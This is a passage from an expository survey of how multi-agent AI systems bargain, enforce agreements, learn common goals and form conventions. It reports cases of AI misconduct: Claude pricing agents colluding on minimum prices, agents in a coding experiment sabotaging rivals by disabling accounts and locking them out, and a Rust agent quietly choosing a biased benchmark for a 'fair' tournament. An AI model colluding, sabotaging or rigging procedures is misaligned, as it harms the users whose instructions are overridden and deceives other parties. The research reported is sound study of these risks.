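Nash's last property is also open to dispute. Suppose a damaged runway makes plan C impossible. Nash's rule still selects B, even though the government's agent has lost its favourite option and might therefore be in a weaker bargaining position.

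A weighted sum gives the agents a standard that they could apply to every later decision, much like a common reward. Nash's rule only selects a bargain, which each agent can accept purely to serve its original goal.

### When the agents disagree about the facts

So far the two agents have agreed about how likely each outcome is. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) uses the example of a cake to show what happens when they disagree. Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide the cake for them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

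They could tell the robot to cut the cake in half, which would give each 20. Or they could bet, so that Alice gets the whole cake if it is red and Bob gets it if it is green. Each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from the bet, so both prefer the bet to an even split.

A group that adds its members' utilities with equal weights has to reject this bet, because a whole cake for one person gives a total of 30 and two halves give 40, whatever the colour. The group could accept the bet if it shared Alice's view of the colour and gave her utility most of the weight, but that would hardly be a compromise.

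The economist Philippe Mongin calls this kind of agreement "spurious unanimity", because the parties agree on the choice but not on the reasons for it. He wrote *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015) in 1997, two years after he published a proof that the problem is general. He proved that a group cannot have one set of probabilities and one utility function, and also respect every unanimous preference of its members, unless the members have identical probabilities or identical utilities. The proof needs some technical assumptions, and under weaker versions of the unanimity condition such a group is possible only with some form of dictatorship.

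Mongin responded by giving up the idea that unanimity always counts. He argued that an impartial observer should look at people's reasons as well as their preferences, and that an agreement based on conflicting reasons has no authority. Later work took up this idea, including *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (2022), which describes how to weaken the Pareto condition so that it no longer covers spurious unanimity.

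One way to do this is to follow a unanimous preference only when the members also agree on the probabilities. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) explains that this can still go wrong, because agents with different private information may agree only by coincidence. For example, suppose two relief agents were both 95% sure that a runway was usable, and each then received a different warning that lowered this to 80%. They agree on 80% and both want to land. But if the warnings are independent, together they should lower the probability to about 46%. The agents would do better to share their information before they vote.

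*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) does the opposite, keeping the bet and giving up the single set of beliefs. Critch considers two parties, such as two countries, that could build one powerful AI system to serve them both. If they can't agree on what it should do, they may build rival systems and start an arms race. He therefore looks for policies that are Pareto optimal when each party judges by its own beliefs, meaning that no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for the other.

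He proves that such a system must use each party's own beliefs to work out how well an action serves that party. It must also give more weight over time to the party whose beliefs predicted its observations better. At each step, it chooses the action that maximises

w₁P₁(o)E₁[U₁] + w₂P₂(o)E₂[U₂]

Here w₁ and w₂ are the starting weights, P₁(o) and P₂(o) are the probabilities, under each party's beliefs, of everything the system has observed so far (given its own actions), and E₁ and E₂ are each party's expectations about what happens next.

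Suppose the robot starts with equal weights and sees a red cake. Alice had given this a probability of 0.9 and Bob 0.1. The update is:

- Alice: 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45
- Bob: 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05
- Rescaled to add up to 1: 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob

If the robot gives Alice the whole cake, the weighted total is now 0.9 × 30 = 27. Cutting it in half gives 20, and giving it all to Bob gives 3, so Alice gets the cake, as in the bet. If she had been only 60% sure of red and Bob 60% sure of green, her new weight would be 0.6. Giving her the whole cake would score 18, less than the 20 for halving it, so the robot would cut it in half. This also fits their wishes, since at 60% neither would want the bet.

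No fixed weights can produce this behaviour. If Alice's weight is fixed between one third and two thirds, the robot cuts every cake in half, and if her weight is higher, she gets every cake, whatever its colour.

The effect can be large. If one party gives each observation a probability of 0.6 and the other gives it 0.5, then after 20 observations the first party's weight has grown about 38-fold relative to the other's. A party can lose nearly all its influence because it was slightly worse at forecasting, even if there was nothing wrong with its values. Critch acknowledges that this seems counterintuitive, but points out that parties who refuse such terms are turning down a deal that both would prefer at the time of signing.

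I don't think Mongin and Critch are answering quite the same question.

Mongin asks what an impartial observer should want for a group, and to such an observer, the bet wastes cake. Critch asks instead what two wary parties would agree to, since they may reject a system that refuses a deal they both want. Critch's question seems closer to the situation of AI agents that act for separate principals.

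Under Critch's result, a system that serves only the first party is also Pareto optimal, so the parties still have to bargain over the starting weights. Even the right weights may not determine a single bargain. In the relief example, every lottery between A and B has the same equal-weight sum of 12, so the agents would need something like Nash's rule to choose among them. Critch assumes that both parties know each other's beliefs and have already learned what they can from them. He also notes that a party may have reason to exaggerate how good its fallback is.

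Alice and Bob still want what they wanted before. The robot's priorities change, but by a rule that Alice and Bob chose in advance. The robot is given its goal, which its owners formed through bargaining.

### Why an agreement needs enforcement

Once the cake turns out to be red, Bob gets nothing and has good reason to regret the bet. He can't back out, but only because the robot cuts the cake. When agents have to carry out an agreement themselves, each may be tempted to break it, and if they foresee this, they may never agree at all. A joint commitment gives an agent a duty to its partners, but it doesn't reduce what the agent gives up by keeping it.

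Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, remove the temptation to defect with formal contracts, in which learning agents agree in advance to transfer reward between themselves under certain conditions. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. Each player therefore does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

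Now suppose they sign a contract under which a defector pays the other player 1.5. If the partner cooperates, a player gets −1 by cooperating and −1.5 by defecting. If the partner defects, the player gets −1.5 by cooperating and −2 by defecting. Cooperating is now better whatever the partner does, and any fine above 1 would have the same effect. Both players have reason to sign, because each expects −1 with the contract and −2 without it.

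In the general version, one agent proposes a contract and any other agent can veto it. If they all accept, the contract adds to some agents' rewards and subtracts the same total from others', depending on the situation and on what the agents do. They remain free to choose any action. Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if the agents can observe everything and the range of possible contracts is wide enough, every stable outcome maximises the agents' total reward. ("Stable" here means that no agent could gain by changing its own behaviour at any point in the game.)

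In the proof, the proposer can offer the others just enough to match what they would get without a contract, and keep the rest. If the two relief agents could transfer utility, the NGO's agent could propose plan A with a transfer of 1 to itself, which would give it 11 and the government's agent 1. If the government's agent made the proposal, it could get 10 and leave the NGO's agent with 2. Both outcomes satisfy the theorem because the total is 12 either way. The theorem also treats the two agents' rewards as amounts of the same thing, which is the comparison that Nash's rule was meant to avoid.

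Christoffersen and colleagues tested contracts with groups of two, four and eight learning agents. In a game called Cleanup, agents earn reward by eating apples, which grow only while a nearby river is clean. Cleaning the river earns nothing, so selfish agents leave it to the others. A contract lets the apple-eaters give some of their reward to another agent for each piece of waste it removes. In another game, cars block an ambulance that loses 100 points for every step it is delayed, while each car loses only 1. The cars would never promise to wait without getting something in return, but a contract lets the ambulance give them points for waiting.

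Ordinary learning algorithms worked with contracts in the simplest games but did poorly in larger versions of Cleanup. The agents were trying to learn which contracts to sign before they knew how to play under them. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore had the agents practise under randomly chosen contracts for the first nine tenths of training, then learn which ones to propose and accept.

In the three more complex games, this two-stage method nearly always matched or beat a central learner that controlled all the agents. It also did far better than selfish agents without contracts, except in a two-agent game with so much room that the agents hardly got in each other's way. In a simple investment game, it did worse than the central learner, though ordinary learning with contracts did not.

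These results depend heavily on the designers, who wrote the form of each contract by hand and left the agents to settle only a number, such as the price of removing a piece of waste. If more than one agent can propose contracts, the guarantee of the best total no longer holds. Agents also can't break a contract, because the software changes their rewards directly. Deployed language-model agents usually have no such reward to transfer, so they would need something else to enforce a deal, such as money in escrow or a program that controls access to the shared resource.

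Whether a contract changes an agent's goal is somewhat unclear. Formally it does, because a learning system's goal is its reward, and the contract changes that reward. But the agent that cleans the river still only wants to maximise its own reward, and would stop cleaning if the contract no longer rewarded it. The contract makes a clean river a common goal, but only as a means to each agent's own reward.

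Agents can sometimes sustain an agreement without a contract if they expect to meet again. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game among three to eight agents built on Claude, the company's language model. Each had the same wholesale costs and aimed to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once and agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they could not communicate directly, they still matched prices to the penny by watching a public list. Presumably each could see that undercutting would start a price war.

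Repetition doesn't always lead to cooperation, though. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where the agents could talk, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which left them all worse off.

### Training models to negotiate

Language-model agents can also bargain in ordinary words, without putting numbers on each side's preferences. In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open-weight model, to do this better. It negotiated with a frozen copy of itself over 1,100 invented dilemmas, such as which of two patients should get the last ventilator. The two copies received opposing personas from a set of 25 pairs and kept them throughout. For example, one might try to minimise costs and the other to maximise quality.

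The two had up to seven turns, and after each one a second language model judged whether they had agreed on a concrete plan. If they had, the copy in training wrote up the solution and the judge scored it from 0 to 5; otherwise the score was 0. The model negotiated each dilemma eight times, and training made it more likely to talk as it had in the negotiations that scored better. Training adjusted how the model negotiated but not how it wrote up solutions, so that it would learn to bargain rather than summarise.

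The score measured "Collective Agency", an objective from the group's earlier work that combines knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. The researchers had chosen this objective beforehand and told both copies to look for solutions that would promote it. So the two negotiators had opposing personas but started with the same assigned goal.

During training, the agreement rate rose from about 91% to 97%, and the average number of rounds fell from about 2.3 to 1.9. The model mostly became more consistent, since the worst score in each group of eight rose from about 1.6 to 3.9, while the best was already high early on.

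A different judge compared the negotiating model's solutions to 100 new conflicts with the original model's. When the models chose their words with some randomness, the judge preferred the negotiating model's solutions in 63% of the comparisons with a clear verdict. When they always chose the most likely word, the figure was 57%, with a standard deviation of almost 10 points over three runs, so the improvement there is uncertain. A model trained for Collective Agency without negotiation resolved conflicts worse than the original, winning about 40% of comparisons, but it beat the negotiating model on Collective Agency itself when the questions were open-ended.

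One test case shows a typical agreement. A client tells a therapist about a serious crime for which someone else is in prison. One persona wants to protect confidentiality and the other wants justice for the prisoner. The trained model proposes that the therapist persuade the client to confess voluntarily. Both personas can accept this without giving anything up, but if the client refuses, the therapist still has to choose between confidentiality and justice for the prisoner.

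The experiment kept the personas' goals fixed. Training changed how the model negotiates, and the rewards may also have drawn it towards Collective Agency. Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that quicker agreement may just mean premature compromise, and they didn't measure how well the solutions served both personas. They also didn't test which part of the training made the difference, so it could have been the practice with dilemmas rather than the negotiation.

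### Three agents with incompatible instructions

In another experiment, Anthropic gave three copies of the same Claude model incompatible instructions. Each had to rewrite the same Python program in a different programming language. All three worked on the same copy of the program, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 episodes of up to four hours each for every model it tested.

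All the models soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose, and started to sabotage those agents. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down the others' programs, and disguised their own code as a rival's. Many episodes ended when one agent locked the others out. In some, all but one agent gave up.

Other episodes ended in a truce, which Anthropic defined as any resolution that all three agents agreed to. The agents worked out that the others had conflicting instructions rather than hostile intentions. In many cases they left written apologies, removed their malicious code and asked a human to decide. With Mythos 5, one of the newest models in the study, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, while most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled.

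Mythos-class models often locked the others out before making peace, and their greater skill let them take forceful action sooner. An observer who arrived at the end would have seen only the truce, which isn't enough to conclude that more capable models are more peaceful.

In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a tournament to measure how well the program ran in each language, with the winner taking over the code. A tournament like this can look fair even when a competitor chooses the measure to suit itself. The agent that had been told to use Rust, a language known for speed, looked for a test that would seem neutral to the others but would probably favour Rust. In its reasoning, it called the idea "self-serving but genuinely principled" and reminded itself not to be caught "metric shopping". The losers accepted the result and gave up the code.

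The Rust agent's trick resembles the one with the relief plans, where changing the units used in the sum was enough to get plan A selected. Agents can agree on a procedure in good faith and still get an outcome that one of them arranged. It would be safer for the agents to agree on the measure before any of them knows which language it favours, or to let someone with no stake in the choice pick it.

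The truces are mainly evidence that the agents changed their behaviour. An agent that stops fighting and asks a human what to do may still be trying to carry out its instruction, and may only have realised that force is the wrong way to do it. The tournaments are stronger evidence of changed goals, because the losers stopped pursuing what their users had asked for. But a loser might have adopted "use whichever language performs best" as its new goal, or it might have kept its old goal and complied only because of the deal. An experimenter could distinguish these cases by removing the Rust agent after the tournament and seeing whether the others went back to their own languages.

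Whether the agents call a truce or hold a tournament may matter more to the users than what went on inside the agents. In a truce, the agents stop and ask, so the people who gave the conflicting instructions can sort out the conflict themselves. If the agents hold a tournament instead, two of the users lose what they asked for through a deal they never saw.

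## Can agents learn which goals to pursue together?

The relief agents could negotiate because each already had a goal and could put it into words. Agents that learn by trial and error can also end up pursuing a common goal, even when no designer has told them which one and they start without a common language.

### Agents that choose their own goals

An autotelic agent (from the Greek words for "self" and "end") picks a goal, tries to reach it and rewards itself if it succeeds. By repeating this with many goals, it learns skills that nobody assigned it to learn. The idea comes partly from research on infants, who invent their own goals when they play.

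Some goals, like lifting a heavy box, take two agents. An autotelic agent that picks such a goal will usually fail unless the other agent happens to pick it too. Nisioti, Masquil and colleagues studied this problem in *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022), using two simulated agents in a room with six landmarks on its walls. Each goal is either a single landmark, which one agent can reach alone, or a pair of landmarks, which the agents have to cover between them. Covering a pair gives twice the reward of reaching a single landmark.

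That makes 6 individual goals and 15 cooperative ones. If both agents choose at random, they choose the same cooperative goal in about 3% of episodes (15 in 441). Different goals are sometimes compatible, but in many episodes at least one agent is attempting something impossible.

This could hold the agents back by giving them too little practice at cooperating, or by teaching them the wrong lessons, because an agent that fails can't tell whether it acted badly or its partner wanted something else. To find out which, Nisioti and colleagues told each agent the other's goal. The agents learned to recognise impossible combinations of goals but still did about as badly as before, so the main problem seems to be lack of practice.

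Their solution is the "goal-coordination game", which the agents play before each episode:

1. Each agent keeps a table with a row for every goal and a column for every message it could send. Each entry estimates how much reward the agent gets when it combines that goal with that message. All entries start at zero.
2. The program picks one agent at random as the leader. The other is the follower.
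3. The leader draws a goal at random, looks along that goal's row, and sends a message, favouring messages with high entries.
4. The follower looks down the column for that message in its own table and picks a goal, favouring goals with high entries.
5. Both agents act. Each gets a reward only if its own goal is met, and neither sees the other's goal or reward.
6. After a batch of episodes, each agent moves the entries it used a tenth of the way towards the average reward it got with them. It also uses the episodes to get better at reaching its goals.

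The messages mean nothing at first. If both agents happen to associate message 7 with the same pair of landmarks, they succeed more often when they use it, so the entries rise and the agents use it again. The meaning of message 7 is a convention, much like the choice of widget A.

To test what the agents had learned, Nisioti and colleagues assigned both agents the same goal and measured their average reward:

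| How the agents got their goals in training | Reward in the final test |
|---|---|
| Each chose independently | 0.828 |
| A central program gave both the same goal half the time | 0.913 |
| Goal-coordination game | 0.914 |
| A central program always gave both the same goal | 0.917 |

Agents that play the game do nearly as well as agents under central control, even though the game doesn't reward them for agreeing. But agents given the same goal only half the time also do nearly as well, so they seem to need regular practice with common goals rather than constant agreement.

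In one run, a pair was worth four times as much as a single landmark, and some followers learned to take advantage of this. When the message meant the leader was heading for a single landmark, the follower chose a pair that included that landmark and went to the other one. Nisioti and colleagues compare this to buying pasta sauce because your housemate has said they will buy pasta.

They present the agents' agreement on goals as a measure of "shared intentionality", the human ability to attend to a goal together and know that we are doing so, but agreement measures less than that. The follower with the sauce relies on a leader that has no commitment to it, and an agent that finds its way blocked can't tell its partner, because the only message is sent before the episode starts. The agents learn to have the same goal, but their goals are still parallel in the sense of the convoy example.

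Language models let agents choose from far more than 21 goals. *MAGELLAN* (2025) describes a single autotelic language-model agent that predicts how fast it is improving at different goals and prioritizes those where it expects to make progress. A team of such agents would need to coordinate even more than the two agents in the room did, because agents choosing independently are less likely to pick the same goal when there are more goals. People may also find the agents' choices hard to anticipate, since language models choose goals differently from humans, as the title of *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) states.

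### Agents that evolve a concern for one another

The agents in the room choose among goals, but people decided what counts as success. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) let the reward change in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*. Groups of five agents played either Cleanup, the river-cleaning game from the contract experiments, or Harvest, where apples grow back only near other apples, so picking too many destroys the supply.

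Each agent's reward has two parts:

rᵢ = rᵢᴱ + u(fᵢ)

Here rᵢᴱ is the reward from the game, which comes mostly from apples, and fᵢ is a list of how much reward each of the five agents has received recently. A small neural network, u, turns this list into an extra reward or penalty. Depending on the network's settings, an agent may gain or lose when the others do well.

The agents learned to play by ordinary reinforcement learning. Meanwhile, a slower process of simulated evolution copied the more successful networks and made small random changes to them. When each agent had its own reward network and evolution favoured agents that collected more for themselves, the networks came to reward selfish behaviour. With randomly chosen partners, these agents did no better in Cleanup than agents without a reward network, whose total score ended near zero.

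Wang and colleagues then gave all five agents in an episode the same reward network. Evolution still selected ways of playing by each agent's own score, but it selected reward networks by the whole group's score. The groups now did about as well as agents whose reward researchers had written by hand to make them averse to inequality.

The network that evolved in Cleanup was simple and mostly rewarded agents when others received rewards. The Harvest network was more complex, perhaps because agents there also have to respond when someone picks too much. Evolving such a network is closer to forming a value than a goal, because the same standard applies to every apple and every episode. But a value that evolved in one game may not suit the other.

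Nobody specified how much the agents should care about each other's apples, but people did decide that evolution should favour reward networks that helped the group. Selecting for this is much like giving the agents a common reward, except that it shapes what they want instead of rewarding them directly. The agents also knew each other's rewards exactly, which agents with different owners rarely would.

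### Agents that learn to reward one another

Agents can also influence each other's rewards without evolution or a group score. In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) let each agent give the others extra reward for what they do. Each agent learns which behaviour to reward by checking whether rewarding it increases the agent's own reward from the game.

A giver can't check the effect of a reward immediately, because the reward changes the recipient's behaviour only after the recipient has learned from it. So the agents play once, and the recipients learn from their total reward. Then they play again, and each giver adjusts its incentives according to how well it did the second time. When Yang and colleagues instead treated giving a reward as another action for an ordinary learning algorithm, the results varied widely from run to run.

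The prisoner's dilemma from the example with contracts, with the same payoffs, shows how the updates work. Let θ be the probability that agent 2 cooperates, and let c and d be what agent 1 gives it for cooperating and for defecting. Without incentives, agent 2 always gains 1 by defecting, so after each round its probability changes as follows:

θ ← θ + a(c − d − 1)

Agent 1 always gains 2 when agent 2 cooperates, since it gets −1 instead of −3, or 0 instead of −2. It therefore changes its incentives like this:

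c ← c + 2ab  
d ← d − 2ab

The numbers a and b set how fast the agents learn. Suppose a is 0.1, b is 1, agent 2 starts with a 50% chance of cooperating, and both incentives start at zero. A negative d is a fine for defecting.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c − d | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| θ afterwards | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 1 |

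Agent 2 cooperates less at first, because the incentives don't yet make up for what it loses by cooperating. Once the difference between the incentives exceeds 1, it cooperates more and more. Yang and colleagues prove that if both agents give incentives in this way, both end up cooperating.

If only agent 1 gives incentives, the same formula predicts a much worse result for agent 2. Agent 1 receives nothing for cooperating, so its probability of cooperating falls by 0.1 each round until it always defects. Yang and colleagues saw this when they paired one of their agents with an ordinary learner. The ordinary learner cooperated, their agent defected, and the combined score from the game was close to −3.

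In the proof and in the experiments on this game, giving incentives doesn't reduce the giver's own reward. That makes cooperation easier than it was with contracts, where one agent's gain was another's loss. In the other games, incentives do count against the giver. In one of them, the Escape Room, one agent has to pull a lever and lose 1 point so that another can leave through a door and earn 10. Two agents that could give incentives came close to the best possible total of 9, while ordinary learners did worse than if they had never moved.

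In Cleanup, one agent learned to clean the river while the other collected nearly all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Unlike the agents with contracts, the apple-picker had to learn what to reward. For much of training, it gave larger rewards for successful cleaning than for firing the cleaning beam and missing. Late in training, it began to reward misses as well. Yang and colleagues suggest that it may have "forgotten" the difference because its partner no longer missed.

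The cleaner therefore formed its goal under another agent's influence, but the goal isn't necessarily fair or shared. An agent in this system can't refuse a reward, even one that leads it to act against its original interests. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how to stop agents from exploiting one another this way.

### Cooperation with unchanged rewards

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, leave every agent's reward alone and change how the agent learns from it. An action's "advantage" is how much better it turns out than what the agent could expect on average in that situation. Ordinary learning makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive. Advantage Alignment adds a second term:

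A*ₜ = A¹ₜ + βγ ( Σₖ﹤ₜ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A¹ₖ ) A²ₜ

A¹ₜ and A²ₜ are the advantages of the current action for the agent and its partner, β sets the weight of the new term, and γ discounts over time. The sum in brackets is positive if things have gone well for the agent so far and negative if they have gone badly.

Suppose helping lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 3, and that βγ is 0.5. If the sum in brackets is 2, the result is −1 + 0.5 × 2 × 3 = 2, so the agent becomes more likely to help. If the sum is −2, the result is −4, so the agent becomes less likely to help. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents trained this way play roughly tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying their partner's last move.

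This can benefit a selfish agent because its partner is learning too. Duque and colleagues assume the partner tries to maximise its own reward and prefers actions with a higher value for itself. The agent can then encourage the partner to treat it well by making that worthwhile for the partner.

Agents trained on the sum of both players' rewards in a bargaining game did well with each other, but they never learned to retaliate, so selfish agents exploited them. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other and still did reasonably well against a partner that always defected. Training agents on a common reward can therefore leave them vulnerable to agents that don't share it.

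In a seven-player game much like Harvest, the best Advantage Alignment agent scored 1.63, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the level of a trained selfish agent. No other method averaged more than 0.94. Duque and colleagues chose the best agent from ten training runs, so an agent from a typical run may score lower.

They prove that the method preserves Nash equilibria (situations where no player gains by changing strategy alone), so training doesn't disturb agents that have settled into stable cooperation. But two agents that always defect are also in equilibrium, and the extra term doesn't move them away from it.

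Each Advantage Alignment agent still pursues its original reward, and it helps others because doing so increases that reward. The agents don't form a common goal, whereas the cleaner and the apple-picker arguably do.

### Recent work with language models

Since 2025, researchers have applied several of these ideas to language models. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) uses Advantage Alignment to train models for social dilemmas, aiming to make them cooperative but hard to exploit. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) extends the formula to larger groups by adding up the advantages of all the other agents.

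Language models can also steer each other's learning in less friendly ways. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), models playing repeated games influenced what their opponents learned, leading them in some games to outcomes that maximised the models' own payoffs and in others to outcomes that benefited both. We can therefore infer little about whether agents will cooperate from their ability to influence each other's learning.

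Agents may not need a special learning rule to cooperate. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained sequence models, the broad family that includes language models, with many different partners. The models learned to adapt to a new partner within a single episode, without built-in assumptions about how that partner learns. Weis and colleagues conclude that ordinary training with varied partners could be a practical route to cooperation. If they are right, developers could produce cooperative agents without intending to.

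Other researchers derive rewards from the agents' own interactions. In *CoMAS* (2025), language-model agents discuss problems and a model acting as judge turns their discussion into rewards, with no outside check of the answers. The survey *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026) describes related methods that reward an agent when its contribution corrects or persuades the others. Rewarding persuasion is risky because agents can persuade each other of something false. *CoMAS* reports that its rewards prevented agents from gaming the score, but those rewards still depend on the judge's standards.

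*Economy of Minds* (2026) uses a market in which agents take part in auctions and trade with each other, and selection favours those that build up wealth. The agents come to specialise and coordinate without a central controller. Because only their prompts change and the underlying language model stays fixed, they may be limited in what new skills they can acquire.

### What people still decide

In every one of these methods, people fix something that the agents can't change:

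| Method | What the agents work out | What people set |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-coordination game | What each message means and which goals to pursue together | The list of goals, the test of success and the higher reward for pairs |
| Evolved rewards | How much each other's rewards matter | The group's score as the measure of fitness, and what the reward network can see |
| Learned incentives | Which behaviour to reward in others | Each agent's reward from the game, and the rule that agents can't refuse incentives |
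| Advantage Alignment | When to help and when to retaliate | Every agent's reward, and the extra term in the learning rule |
| Rewards from discussion | How to contribute to a discussion | The judge and how it turns discussion into a score |
| Agent economy | Which agent specialises in what | The rules of the market and the underlying model |

Nisioti and colleagues point out that autotelic agents could in principle learn their own way of representing goals, which would ease the first of these limits, but their experiments used a fixed list of goals. With a fixed list of districts, the relief agents might become very good at choosing which one to supply together, but they could never choose a valley left off the list.

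## How do conventions and norms arise among language-model agents?

Language-model agents can come to act alike without any change to the underlying model, because each agent chooses its action after reading what others have done. This differs from agents that learn by trial and error, which come to act alike because training changes them.

Researchers often study this with the naming game, in which players have to settle on a name for something and any name will do as long as they all use it. In the classic computer version, each agent keeps a list of words. A speaker says a word from its list, or invents one if the list is empty. If the word is also on the listener's list, both agents delete all their other words. If not, the listener adds it. After enough random meetings, the whole population uses one word, even though agents only interact in pairs.

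Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, replaced these simple rules with language models. (*Science Advances* published the study in 2025.) Their standard game works like this:

1. A program picks two of 24 agents at random.
2. Each agent gets a prompt with the rules, a list of ten letters in random order, and a record of its last five encounters, including both players' choices and the points it won or lost.
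3. Both agents pick a letter at the same time.
4. If the letters match, each agent gets 100 points. If they differ, each loses 50.
5. Each agent adds the result to its record and drops the oldest entry once the record is full.

The prompt tells agents to maximise their own points. It doesn't mention that they belong to a group, and nothing rewards the group for agreeing.

Flint Ashery and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three generations of Meta's Llama model, and groups of agents running each model still settled on a single letter. All but those running the oldest model, Llama 2, did so within about 15 rounds, with each agent having one or two encounters per round on average. Llama 3 agents also reached agreement in groups of 200 and with all 26 letters to choose from. The larger groups needed about as many rounds as the smaller ones.

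The agents behaved much like the robots that had to choose between two widgets. In a version with only two letters, a Llama 3.1 agent repeated its first choice 99.4% of the time if it had matched its partner's, and switched 97.3% of the time if it hadn't. Shoham and Tennenholtz had to write a learning rule for their robots, whereas here the rule came from the language model. The prompt helped a little by telling agents that examining the history was important.

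### A preference that no single agent has

When Llama 3 groups could choose from the full alphabet, they always settled on A, although equally good letters should each win about equally often. This happened because a single agent with no record already preferred A to every other letter.

The results with only Q and M are harder to explain. Llama 3.1 agents with no record chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is consistent with no preference, yet all 40 groups of these agents settled on M.

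The preference for M appears once agents have a little history. An agent that plays M when its partner plays Q, and then Q when its partner plays M, has failed twice and goes back to M 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, it goes back to Q only 45% of the time. By the third encounter, agents choose M about 56% of the time overall. M is then more likely to produce a match, and agents repeat choices that matched, so the small advantage grows until the whole group uses M.

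A developer who tested one agent at a time, with an empty record, would not find this bias. Flint Ashery and colleagues found a similar bias with other prompts and with random strings of characters in place of letters. They also found it in a version of Llama 3.1 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions, which suggests that this training doesn't cause the bias.

### Committed minorities

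To test how firmly a convention holds, Flint Ashery and colleagues started with groups in which every agent remembered only one letter. They then added committed agents that always used the other letter. The table gives the smallest share of committed agents that switched the whole group to their letter.

| Model | Groups that settled on M when free to choose | Share needed to replace M with Q | Share needed to replace Q with M |
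|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 36 of 40 | 67% | 46% |
| Llama 3 | 40 of 40 | 12.5% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 | 40 of 40 | 42% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 of 40 | 21% | 21% |

The zero means that when all the Llama 3.1 agents started with Q, they switched to M without any committed agents. Claude is the only model with the same threshold in both directions, which fits its weaker preference. It may even have had no preference between these two letters, since 40 flips of a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time.

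The shares are rough because they come from ten runs per test, or three for Llama 3, which also had a larger group and a shorter memory than the others. They still vary far more than one would expect from similar games with human players, where the threshold was about 25%.

Newer models show the same lopsidedness. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) calculated how large a committed group must be to change the convention in large populations of agents built on several open-weight models, using words for emotions as the options. With a DeepSeek model, a committed group of 3% could move the population from one word to another, but the reverse change took more than 63%. We can therefore infer little about a population's resistance to one alternative from its resistance to another.

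### Agreement without a reward

In the naming game, agents might agree only because matching earns points. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) describes a version that removes this incentive. Agents remember the last 20 labels they heard, but the prompt offers no reward and doesn't mention agreement.

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, removed the agents' memory as well. The study, published in *Science Advances* in 2026, tested ten models from the Claude, GPT and Llama families. Half the agents in a group started with one arbitrary label, such as "k", and half with another, such as "z". The program picked one agent at a time, showed it a list of everyone else's current labels, and asked it which one to support. The agent couldn't see its own previous choice. The program also swapped the two labels at random, because models sometimes prefer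 one label over the other.

In groups of 50, agents built on GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while those built on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. The original prompt called the other agents "friends", which might encourage an agent to go along with them, but the results stayed broadly the same when the researchers changed the wording.

One formula fitted every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo. Let m be the lead of the first label, which is its share of the group minus the second label's share. The probability that an agent picks the first label is

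P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1]

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and β is the "majority force", or how strongly the agent follows the majority. If β is 0, the agent picks either option with equal probability, and if β is very large, it nearly always sides with the majority, however narrow.

Suppose a group is split 60 to 40, so m is 0.2. With a weak force of 0.5, an agent picks the more popular label with probability ½ [tanh(0.1) + 1], or about 55%. With a strong force of 3, the probability is ½ [tanh(0.6) + 1], or about 77%. In the experiment agents chose one at a time, but it is easier to see what happens if we let everyone choose again at once and take the average result:

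| Share with the more popular label | At the start | After one round | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak force (β = 0.5) | 60% | 55% | 52% | 51% |
| Strong force (β = 3) | 60% | 77% | 96% | 99.6% |

Under the weak force, agents favour the majority by less than its actual lead, so the lead shrinks. Each round multiplies a small lead by roughly β, so small leads grow when β is above 1 and shrink when it is below 1. Physicists use the same formula for a simple model of a magnet, in which each atom tends to line up with the average direction of the rest.

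### Why large groups fail to agree

When the force β is above 1, a lasting majority forms in the group, though its members may not all agree. At β = 1.5, the group stays near a split of 93 to 7.

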